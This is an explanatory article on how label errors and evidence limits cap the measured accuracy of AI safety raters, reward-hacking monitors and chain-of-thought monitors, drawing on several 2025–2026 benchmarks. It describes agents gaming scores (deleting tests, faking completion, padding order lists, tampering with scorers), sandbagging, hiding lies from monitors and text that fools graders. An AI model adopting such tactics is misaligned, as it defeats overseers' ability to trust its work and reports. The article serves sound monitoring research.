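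Some DICES raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. They had apparently misunderstood what to rate. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so these raters' objections were reasonable.

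Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The groups may have had different values, but they may also have read the instructions differently. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policies and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

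A fourth source of disagreement is missing information. A prompt that asks for help breaking into a server might come from a security tester with permission or from a thief, and the text alone may not settle it. Each source calls for a different remedy:

| Source of disagreement | More labelers | A better rule | More context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Removes most of it | Little effect | Little effect |
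| Misunderstood task | Doesn't help if many share the misunderstanding | Clearer instructions remove it | Little effect |
| Unclear policy | Only measures the split | Removes it | Helps in some cases |
| Differing values | Only measures the split | Settles which view counts, but people still disagree | Little effect |
| Missing information | Only measures the uncertainty | Can set a default answer | Removes it |

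If five people each mislabel a random 10% of cases, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.9%. But if 60% of potential labelers misunderstand the task, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time on the affected cases, and a majority vote of 123, the size of the DICES panel, is wrong about 99% of the time.

Given a clear rule, only missing information limits how often a guard can be right. The other sources affect only its measured score.

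### Labeling the prompt or the reply

The DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot were answering a different question from everyone else. Some evaluations build in the same confusion by using labels for prompts to judge what happens in a conversation. Mishra and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in October 2026. They gave about 6,000 prompts to each of seven open-weight models, which produced 41,944 usable replies. Each prompt kept the label from its original dataset. A language model judged whether each reply had complied with a malicious request, and two people checked 1,050 of the replies:

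| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both labeling replies (1,050 replies) | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| Prompt label and judge's reply label (same 1,050) | 62.8% | 0.27 |
| Prompt label and judge's reply label (all 41,944) | 50.5% | 0.06 |

The prompt labels and reply labels agree only 50.5% of the time because about 53% of the prompts are labeled "malicious", while only 3.7% of the replies are harmful. The models usually refused or answered safely. Even if every harmful reply had followed a malicious prompt, the labels could have agreed in only about 50.7% of cases (the 47% of prompts not labeled malicious, plus the 3.7%). The 50.5% is close to that maximum, so it doesn't mean that anyone labeled carelessly.

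The prompt labels also mix two definitions of "malicious". In AdvBench, it means that the prompt asks for something harmful. In two of the other sources, it means prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions, which may not request anything harmful. The two prompt-injection sources supply about 84% of the malicious prompts.

A guard that reproduced the prompt labels perfectly would classify only 50.5% of the replies correctly, and only about 7% of the prompts it flagged would be followed by a harmful reply. A guard that never flagged anything would be correct on 96.3% of the replies.

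A guard that is given only the prompt also has a low ceiling when the goal is to predict harmful replies, because the outcome depends on which model answers. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and 18 from all seven. Such a guard would do best by flagging the prompts that draw harmful replies from most of the models. The published counts only bound the accuracy of this rule, between 97.2% and 98.4%, which is a skill of 25% to 56% relative to never flagging. Letting the guard read the reply, or just telling it which model will answer, would raise this ceiling.

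The two people who labeled replies also disagreed with each other, on 78 of the 1,050 replies. One called 161 replies harmful and the other called 103 harmful, so only the first person called 68 of the disputed replies harmful, and only the second called the other 10 harmful. Random slips would have split more evenly, so the two probably defined harm differently. The judge flagged 163 replies and agreed more often with the first person, so the labels for the whole collection follow the broader definition. More labelers would show how common each view is, but Mishra and colleagues would still have to decide which one the benchmark should use.

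## Reward-hacking monitors and the origin of their labels

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measured goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. A coding agent told to make every test pass can fix the bug or delete the test that exposes it. Both earn a passing grade, so the grade can't serve as the label. To score a reward-hacking monitor, researchers have instead built tasks in which they can compute the right label, asked other models to judge, or had a person check a sample. The monitor's performance ceiling depends on which of these methods they chose.

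### Truth built into the task

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a simulated office task in which an agent reconciles four orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. A hidden verifier checks whether the agent recorded all four orders correctly, regardless of how it marked them.

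An honest agent can also end up with an inflated score, by making mistakes and then marking everything complete. To tell the two apart, Kezendirane replays the agent's recorded actions, undoes the suspected trick and recalculates the score. In three scripted examples with six orders each, only this last step separates the honest failure from the exploits:

| What the agent did | Score shown | Work really done | Score with the trick undone |
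|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, three of them badly | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Checked three orders, marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Checked three orders, removed the other three | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The labels describe what the agent did and can't show whether it meant to cheat. An attempt counts as positive even if it didn't raise the score.

The main test used 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures. The monitors read the full log of actions. A two-rule program, with one rule for each trick, served as a reference:

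| | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged | Peirce score | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, manipulation defined by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, prompt lists the two tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by its effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Two-rule program | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

(The AUC column compares the exploits only with the 29 honest failures that had inflated scores.)

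The program worked from the same log, so its result puts the AUC ceiling at 0.98 or higher. Gemini therefore achieved 60% to 63% of the attainable skill, and label noise can't explain much of the shortfall. With only 14 exploits, though, the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC runs from 0.66 to 0.93, which corresponds to 32% to 90% of the attainable skill.

These figures come from a version of the test in which the monitors also received a record of changes to the order list and completion marks, which is close to the evidence that defines the labels. The record made these monitors worse, although extra information can't lower the ceiling. Gemini's Peirce score was 0.61 with the record and 0.70 without it. The Llama monitor with the two tricks in its prompt scored 0.36 with the record and 0.43 without it.

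Building in the true labels doesn't guarantee enough positive cases either. Kezendirane ran a different agent 300 times to get more honest successes, but the agent attempted only four exploits. Only one honest failure had an inflated score, so the main AUC of 0.75 was based on four comparisons, and Kezendirane treats it as uninformative.

### Exploits that the labels leave out

Built-in labels cover only the tricks the designer thought of. Kezendirane tested this with a third trick, which no prompt or rule mentioned. An agent that has finished two of four orders scores 50%, but it can raise its score to 67% (four of six) by adding two unneeded orders to its list and completing them.

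Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted runs that used this trick. Its explanations usually described the extra work correctly, but it didn't classify the work as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The Llama monitor, given only the log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But every one of its explanations incorrectly stated that the agent had removed required orders.

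If Kezendirane hadn't known about this trick, all 25 runs would have been labeled honest failures. The Llama monitor, which flagged all of them, would have been charged with 25 false alarms, and Gemini, which flagged none of them, would have received a perfect score on them. The near-perfect ceiling applies only to the tricks on the designer's list, and a monitor's score is little evidence of how well it detects others.

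*AutoMonitor-Bench* covers more kinds of misbehavior, but its labels depend more on annotators' judgment. Its 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a benign response to the same request. In 876 of the samples, the misbehavior is specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. The researchers elicited it by adding a loophole to the request, such as a note that an automated reviewer reads the author's comments and might follow instructions in them. Two annotators then checked whether the model had exploited the loophole, and a response counted as gaming only if both agreed that it had. The researchers kept only requests with a clear contrast between the two responses.

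Such a filter makes the labels cleaner partly by removing hard cases. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are obvious and annotators are evenly split on the other 20. Against one annotator's labels, the accuracy ceiling is 90%. If a benchmark keeps only the responses on which two annotators agree, about ten of the contested ones remain, and their labels are no better than coin flips. The best possible monitor then matches about 85 of the remaining 90 labels, which raises the ceiling to 94% even though the annotators are no more reliable. A monitor in use will still have to classify cases like the ten that the benchmark dropped.

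The published scores on specification gaming are far below any plausible ceiling. The benchmark's detailed results cover four old models. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, the models missed 10% to 38% of the gaming and flagged 47% to 65% of the benign responses, giving Peirce scores of 0.15 to 0.32. Some of the false alarms may be reactions to the suspicious request, which is the same for both responses in a pair. Asking for quoted evidence reduced the misses, but for three of the four models it raised the false positive rate by more than it lowered the miss rate.

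Training a monitor on known misbehavior did not ensure that it caught other kinds. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on examples of insecure code cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, but the fine-tuned model missed 86% of the gaming in coding tasks.

### Agreement between model judges

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, combined planted shortcuts with model judges. They asked seven AI agents to build the most accurate predictor they could from a table of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and public test data, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. In another, the training data contained near-copies of test cases. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could be expected to beat 50%.

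Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then classified each run as reward hacking or not, with access to the agent's code, history and scores on both test sets.

| Task | Agreement between judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated users or devices | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-copies | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Coin-flip labels | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| All 1,258 runs | 93.6% | 0.87 |

The Claude judge found hacking in only 11.7% of the coin-flip runs, so a judge that never found any would have agreed with it about 88% of the time, slightly more than the 86.4% observed.

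Prasad and colleagues explain that the two judges applied different thresholds for noise. The smallest version of the task had only 20 public test cases. Random guessing gets at least 14 of them right about 6% of the time, and an agent that tries ten unrelated predictors and submits the best one has a 45% chance of reaching that score. The judges' instructions said that ordinary optimization could count as reward hacking if the result fitted the public test and failed on the hidden one. A judge therefore has to decide how large a gap between the two scores could be luck, and two careful judges can disagree about that.

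A monitor's ceiling also depends on which evidence it can see. In 409 of the runs that both judges called hacking, at least one judge found the exploit in the submitted code, and the cited lines made up a median of 8.7% of that code. On the coin-flip task, the label depended on evidence from the agent's history in all 41 such runs, and the cited steps spanned a median of 52% of that history. A monitor that reads only the final code would have a lower ceiling on that task, as would one that doesn't see the hidden test scores, which are unlikely to exist outside a benchmark.

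Prasad and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with 31 human labels, chosen mostly from difficult cases. In 23 of these cases, the two judges agreed and everyone gave a definite answer. The human label matched the judges' verdict in 18 of them. If the judges were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 93.6% agreement would mean that each was right 96.7% of the time and that both were wrong on only one or two of all 1,258 runs. Yet the human labels differed from their shared verdict in five of the 23 cases. Some of those five labels may be wrong, but the judges probably share some mistakes.

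### Why two similar judges can both be wrong

The two labelers in the earlier example, each right 90% of the time, agreed on 82% of cases because their mistakes were unrelated. Two judges with the same accuracy can agree far more often by making the same mistakes:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Only one right | 18% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
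| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The judges that share mistakes agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are about seven times as likely to be wrong. If one of them supplies the labels, a perfect monitor scores 90%, while the other judge scores 96% when used as a monitor. Human labelers with a common blind spot cause the same problem.

The mistakes in the right-hand column have a correlation of 0.78, which matches the highest correlation between Claude models' errors in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), though Apollo measured errors in severity scores, not yes-or-no verdicts. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions into real coding sessions, and 16 models rated the severity of 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a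 correlation of 0.76, but Gemini models' errors were not similarly correlated with each other. The severity rankings of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but no model's rankings had a correlation above 0.90 with the reference scores.

The reference scores also came from models. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected each session in stages. Unlike the tested models, they were told which failure Apollo had inserted. Apollo's researchers revised this process until it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand. They warn that the setup is circular, since a model does well by agreeing with other models.

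Mistakes in the reference scores can also make two models' errors look more alike than they are. Apollo defines an error as the reference score minus the model's score, so a wrong reference score adds the same amount to every model's error. If the reference were as noisy as the models, two models with unrelated mistakes would show an error correlation of 0.5. This may have inflated the 0.78 correlation, but it would affect all the models, so it doesn't explain why the Claude and GPT families stand out.

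Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different companies' models worked better than running one model repeatedly, because repetition doesn't remove a model's bias. The gain was modest, from a rank correlation with the reference of 0.90 for the best single model to 0.92 for the best group of three.

It is safer to get labels from a judge in a different model family than the monitors it will grade. Prasad and colleagues did something similar when they had GLM-5.2, which was unrelated to any of their agents, rejudge all 1,258 runs. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of them and with Claude on 93.5%. This agreement makes it less likely that the labels depend on one family's quirks, but it can't reveal mistakes that all three judges make.

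### What a human audit adds

For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a person check a much larger set of model-made labels. They collected 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B, mostly under prompts that allowed shortcuts. The agent could edit the tests in some runs, but they were read-only in others. GPT-5.4 labeled 136,900 runs, and a rule marked the remaining 36,661 as honest because they had failed the visible tests without changing them.

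An annotator who couldn't see these labels then reviewed 305 runs, with a language model's help in reading the code. The annotator and the labels agreed on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut in all but nine runs (97.0% agreement). Five of the disagreements were about changes to the test file that the annotator didn't count as shortcuts. Two more were about programs that always printed the same answer, which GPT-5.4 had called shortcuts even though that answer was right for every input. The last two were borderline.

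The 97.0% may obscure a weakness in the labels, because the sample took a set number of runs from each category, however common the category was. It included 25 read-only runs that GPT-5.4 had labeled honest but wrong, and the annotator labeled two of them shortcuts. Such runs seem to make up more than half of the 25,352 read-only runs in the test set. If 8% of them were really shortcuts, about 1,100 shortcuts would be missing from the labels, which include 5,466. A perfect monitor would flag all of these, so its measured precision would be only about 83%. Two borderline cases are far too few to establish this, but a larger sample from that category would be more useful than further checks of obvious cases.

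An earlier version of the labels had a larger gap. Jiang and colleagues at first sent GPT-5.4 only runs that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and skipped very short solutions. When they checked the rest, they found many failed shortcuts and eventually added 8,413 positive labels. A sample of 901 runs that GPT-5.4 still hasn't judged contained five shortcuts.

Even these few remaining errors affect comparisons near the ceiling. When Jiang and colleagues randomly changed a matching share of the unjudged test labels, the differences between monitors' AUCs shifted by up to 0.006. Their own monitor, which combines the agent's internal states with features of its code, had an AUC of 0.997, and a rival that asks the model an extra question about honesty had 0.993. That difference of 0.004 is smaller than the largest of those shifts, so it doesn't show which monitor is better.

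A monitor's score can also be inflated if the monitor uses the same evidence as the labeler. GPT-5.4, the labeler, saw an automatic comparison of the test file before and after each run. A simple classifier that used only features of this comparison had an AUC of 0.988 on runs with editable tests. If the comparison led GPT-5.4 to mislabel a run, it could lead the classifier to the same wrong answer, which would then count as correct.

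### Finer questions have lower ceilings

In the same audit, the annotator and the labels agreed on the exact category of behavior only 78.5% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a program had printed the expected answers or added special handling for the test inputs, and whether an agent had altered the tests or bypassed them.

Agreement between two labelers is not itself a ceiling, but it gives a range for the best possible match with one of them:

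| Question | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent attempt a shortcut? | 97.0% | 97.0% to 98.5% |
| Which of eight categories fits? | 78.5% | 78.5% to 88.6% |

The first range uses the formula for yes-or-no questions from the section on soft labels. With more than two categories, the upper end is the square root of the agreement rate. Both ranges assume that the annotator and GPT-5.4 are independent labelers from the same pool. A monitor that names the right category 85% of the time could therefore be close to its limit, while one that detects shortcuts with 85% accuracy has plenty of room to improve.

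On the 25 runs with the unlisted trick, Kezendirane's Llama monitor correctly judged whether something was wrong every time but never identified what it was. A team could use such a monitor to decide which transcripts to read, but if they relied on its diagnosis to fix the loophole, they would look in the wrong place.

A monitor's measured performance depends on whether the labels record attempted shortcuts or only successful ones. In the *HACKTRACE* test runs with editable tests, the agent attempted 2,478 shortcuts, but only 333 succeeded, meaning they passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. If the labels recorded only successes, a perfect detector of attempts would have a precision of 13%. Monitors trained only on successes had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 on attempts, and most ranked attempts below honest runs. Jiang and colleagues argue that monitors should learn to detect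 attempts, because a failed shortcut is still behavior that training should discourage.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, make a similar distinction for agents that use websites. Their verifier gives one grade for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page gets full marks for its work but fails on the outcome. They report that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but that alone doesn't mean the verifier has reached its ceiling.

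### The same monitor on different agents

Precision changes with the base rate even when the labels are perfect, and agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

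According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and flags 2% of honest runs, whichever agent it watches. In 10,000 runs by each agent, it would do as follows:

| | Cheating rate | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Precision |
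|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 72 | 198 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 369 | 192 | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 720 | 184 | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4,581 | 98 | 98% |

The monitor's Peirce score is 0.88 in every row, so the whole difference in precision comes from the agents.

Precision can change just as much for a single agent. In runs with read-only tests, the shortcut rate fell from about 22% to 0.9% when Jiang and colleagues removed the prompt's permission to take shortcuts. The same hypothetical monitor's precision would fall from 93% to 29%. A precision figure from a benchmark that encourages cheating is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use unless the developer recalculates it for a realistic rate of cheating.

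Label errors also do more damage when cheating is rare. Suppose the labeling process catches every cheat but wrongly marks 0.5% of honest runs as cheating. If an agent's recorded cheating rate is 0.8%, its true rate is only 0.3%, and a perfect monitor would flag just 38% of the runs labeled as cheating. For an agent with a recorded rate of 50.9%, it would flag 99.5%. To estimate the ceiling for an agent that rarely cheats, a developer should recheck every run labeled as cheating and a random sample of the rest. Rechecking the runs labeled as cheating takes little time because there are so few.

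## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another language model, looks for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in the method because a model may write down its intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehavior still goes unnoticed.

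Such a monitor is harder to grade than one that looks for deleted tests, because an influence on a model's decision may leave no record in the files. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposed a way around this problem for OpenAI's models. It defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's actions from the information it is given. This depends on both the model and the monitor, since a monitor that can't read French can't use accurate reasoning written in French.

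The reasoning doesn't have to be complete for a monitor to follow it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. A monitor that can supply that step can still follow the calculation.

### Why nobody can label a single reply

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and the model answers D. The model may have deferred to the professor or reached D by itself. Its reasoning can't be used to label which happened, because the test measures whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence. Asking again without the hint doesn't settle it either, because the second reply is sampled randomly and the answer could change by chance.

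Running a model many times with and without the hint shows how often the hint changes the answer. Guan and colleagues built several tests on this idea, which they call intervention evaluations. One test adds a patient's own diagnosis, and another adds the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute.

OpenAI describes the whole suite as 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The remaining evaluations avoid the labeling problem in other ways. Some use math and physics problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways. A correct answer almost certainly means the model used one of those methods, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't rule out that the model used one, so these tests measure only the true positive rate. Other tests build the label into the task, much like the reward-hacking tests in the previous section.

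### From two rates to a score

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 runs without it. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 30 of the 60 hinted answers as influenced by the hint. Guan and colleagues would score it like this:

1. Subtract the two rates to get the total effect of the hint, which is 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points.
2. Divide the total effect by the rate with the hint. The result, 40/60 or two thirds, is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint can have caused.
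3. Divide the share of hinted answers that the monitor flagged by this minimum share, and cap the result at 1. Here the rescaled true positive rate is 0.50/0.667, or 0.75.
4. Multiply by the true negative rate, which combines the runs with and without the hint.

The full formula is

$$\text{score} = \text{rescaled true positive rate} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{hint}} \times \text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}}}$$

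The first true negative rate is the share of runs the monitor clears among the 40 that had the hint but gave a different answer. The second is the share it clears among all 100 runs without the hint. A monitor with no false alarms therefore scores 0.75. If it clears 90% of the first group and 98% of the second, it scores 0.75 × √(0.90 × 0.98), or 0.70.

Taking the square root of the product prevents good results on the easier group from masking mistakes on the harder one. A monitor that clears all 100 runs without the hint and wrongly flags the other 40 has a pooled true negative rate of 71%, but it scores zero under this formula. The researchers also tell the monitor in every case that the model saw the hint, so that the monitor's instructions are the same for both groups.

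For tests with ordinary labels, the score is simply the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Guan and colleagues prefer this to accuracy or F1 because it doesn't change with the base rate, so they can compare models that misbehave at different rates. The Peirce score has the same advantage, and the two are closely related:

$$\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR} = \text{Peirce score} + \text{miss rate} \times \text{false positive rate}$$

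The extra term means that the product isn't equitable. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25, while flagging everything scores zero.

### The reported score is an upper bound

Step 3 is generous to the monitor, giving it a perfect score for flagging any two thirds of the hinted answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters. It defines causal recall as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. An answer is hint-caused if the model would not have given it without the hint.

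Suppose the hint caused 40 of the 60 hinted answers and the other 20 would have appeared anyway. The monitor flagged 30 of the 60, but nobody knows which group they came from:

| | Flagged among the 40 the hint caused | Flagged among the other 20 | Causal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |

The reported 0.75 is the best case. If T is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and R is the minimum share that the hint caused, the general result is

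$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right) \;\le\; \text{causal recall} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{T}{R}\right)$$

With T = 1/2 and R = 2/3, the lower end is (1/6)/(2/3), or 0.25, and the upper end is (1/2)/(2/3), or 0.75.

The formula assumes that the hint makes the hinted answer more common and that the runs with and without the hint are otherwise identical. The model, its settings and the grading must stay the same, and each run must start fresh. The formula still holds if the hint sometimes pushes the model away from the hinted answer. In that case, more than 40 of the 60 hinted answers are hint-caused, and the possible range of causal recall narrows. With 48 hint-caused answers, the range is 18/48 to 30/48, or 0.375 to 0.625. With all 60, causal recall is exactly 0.50. The range always stays between 0.25 and 0.75.

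Fu and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers, including Guan, independently published equivalent bounds on October 20, 2026.

### Why more runs may not help

More runs would measure the three rates (60%, 20% and the 50% that the monitor flags) more precisely. But the best and worst cases in the table produce exactly the same three rates, so even unlimited runs wouldn't show which case holds. Similarly, three annotators couldn't distinguish the two sets of transcripts in the section on soft labels.

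If neither end of the range has reached 0 or 1, its width is the hinted answer's rate without the hint, divided by the total effect. In the example that is 20/40, or 0.50. A harder-to-guess answer narrows the range. Here the hinted answer always appears in 60% of runs with the hint, and the monitor always flags half of those:

| Rate without the hint | Minimum share caused | Reported true positive rate | Possible causal recall |
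|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 92% | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 |

The reported rate doubles from top to bottom even though the monitor flags the same share of hinted answers throughout. So on these tests the score depends on a base rate, which the metric was supposed to avoid. Guan and colleagues recommend using questions where the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, such as open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

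The worst case would require a monitor that mostly flags the wrong replies. This could happen if a model tends to mention that the professor agrees when it solved the problem itself, but not when it gave in to the professor. Guan and colleagues handwrote examples in which the model mentions the added information but doesn't rely on it, and their monitor rarely flagged them. This makes the worst case less likely for that monitor, although real replies may be less clear than handwritten ones.

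The lower bound can also be too strict. Suppose a model defers to the professor in one run but would have guessed D anyway. The hint influenced the reasoning without changing the answer, so a monitor that flags this reply correctly detects the influence, but the flag doesn't count toward causal recall.

In practice the gap is often smaller than in the worked example. Fu and colleagues used three monitors to score three models on 12 tasks with both the upper and lower bounds. Before any further training, the average upper and lower scores differed by 4 to 9 points out of 100. The researchers then used three methods to train the models to explain the influence of added information. The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and method, and the lower score rose in 26. But on one task with hints for logic problems, one model's upper score rose by 12 points while its lower score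 fell by 6, so the result would have looked like an improvement to anyone who saw only the upper score.

### A rule that reads no reasoning

A rule that ignores the reasoning can also outscore the monitor, and the bounds on recall don't address this weakness in the score. One such rule flags every reply whose answer matches the hint. In the worked example, it flags all 60 hinted answers and clears the other 40 runs with the hint. Its only counted mistakes are the 20 matching answers among the 100 runs without the hint. It therefore scores 1 × √(1 × 0.80), or 0.89, compared with the monitor's 0.75.

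As many as 20 of the rule's 60 flags on hinted answers may be wrong, but the formula doesn't count them as errors because nobody can identify them. Guan and colleagues recognized that a monitor could inflate its score this way, and they wrote examples by hand partly to check for it. A more direct safeguard would be to publish the rule's score next to the monitor's, as suggested earlier for the keyword rule.

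Lowering the rate without the hint narrows the range for causal recall but raises this rule's score further, to √0.95, or about 0.97, at a rate of 5%. The rule is also nearly always right, since a model that gives an unlikely answer only after seeing a hint was almost certainly influenced by it. So a high ceiling on this score doesn't mean that the reasoning is very informative, because a monitor could reach it by looking only at the answer.

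### Hints that do nothing

Everything so far treats the two rates as known, but the researchers estimate them from 30 runs with the hint and 30 without. A hint with no effect will still appear to raise the rate of the hinted answer on nearly half of all questions. The original method kept every question with an apparent increase, including those where the hint did nothing. On those questions, it counted a monitor's correct findings of no influence as misses.

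A bad monitor can also score well when the hint has a weak effect. If the hint raises the rate from 45% to 50%, the minimum share caused by the hint is 10%. A monitor that flags 10% of all runs at random then has a rescaled true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0.90, so it scores 0.90 even though its causal recall is only 0.10.

Guan and colleagues changed the method in April 2026. They now split each question's runs at random, with 18 of each kind in the first part and 12 in the second. They keep a question only if the effect in the first part is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and calculate the score from the second part. Using the same runs for both steps would favor questions where chance had exaggerated the effect. With this filter, the 40-point effect in the worked example would pass about three quarters of the time, and the five-point effect about 6% of the time.

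The change led the researchers to withdraw one of their findings. A test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly so that OpenAI won't withhold it from use, had shown monitorability falling late in a training run. When the researchers read the replies, many of the wrong answers turned out to be probably just mistakes. Under the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onward, so the researchers no longer consider the later scores reliable enough to report.

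### What the monitor can see

Guan and colleagues gave their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, three sets of inputs: only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), only the reasoning, and everything. The monitor did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions alone, and it generally did best with everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, because its reasoning was less useful to the monitor than that of any other model tested, while its actions were relatively revealing.

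The inputs change the ceiling as well as the score, because the Bayes error depends on what the monitor sees. Here is an invented set of 50 bad and 50 harmless runs:

| Actions | Reasoning | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Admits it | 20 | 0 |
| Suspicious | Silent | 10 | 5 |
| Normal | Admits it | 15 | 0 |
| Normal | Silent | 5 | 45 |

The best strategy for a monitor that sees only actions is to flag the 35 runs whose actions look suspicious. This catches 30 of the 50 bad runs and clears 45 of the 50 harmless ones, so the monitor's ceiling on the product score is 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.54. A monitor that sees only the reasoning has a ceiling of 0.70 × 1, or 0.70. A monitor that sees both can flag any run that looks suspicious in either way, which raises the ceiling to 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. A score of 0.54 is therefore the best an actions-only monitor can achieve, while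 a monitor with access to both could still improve from 0.54 to 0.81.

More input doesn't always help real monitors. In a few of OpenAI's training runs, the model's final response included text that fooled the monitor and seemed designed to persuade the model grading the response. Kezendirane's monitors also did worse when given an extra record of the agent's changes.

Guan and colleagues also improved scores on many of their tests by asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. This gives the monitor new evidence, so it can raise the ceiling. Letting a weak monitor think for longer raised its scores too, and helped more when it could read the model's reasoning. Because longer thinking adds no evidence, it can only bring the monitor closer to the existing ceiling.

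Even a monitor with access to everything can lack the evidence it needs. In one group of Guan and colleagues' tests, the agent's tools fail or the task lacks essential information, and the agent misbehaves by pretending to have finished. In some of these cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the lie, probably because such a simple lie takes no planning. In their other misbehavior tests, the only misses they found seemed to come from wrong labels.

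Wrong labels also produced false alarms. In two sabotage tests, the monitor often flagged agents that had tried and failed to carry out a harmful side task. The labels counted these failed attempts as harmless, a problem shared by labels that record only successful reward hacks. The researchers removed some of these cases, which raises the performance ceiling.

### The ceiling changes with the model

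A performance ceiling estimated on one model may not hold for the next. Late in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* both reported signs that newer models can be harder to monitor.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a ceiling estimated at one reasoning length might not apply to the same model at another. An operator could often make reasoning much easier to monitor by replacing a large model with a smaller one that thinks for longer. This would sacrifice little capability but increase computing costs.

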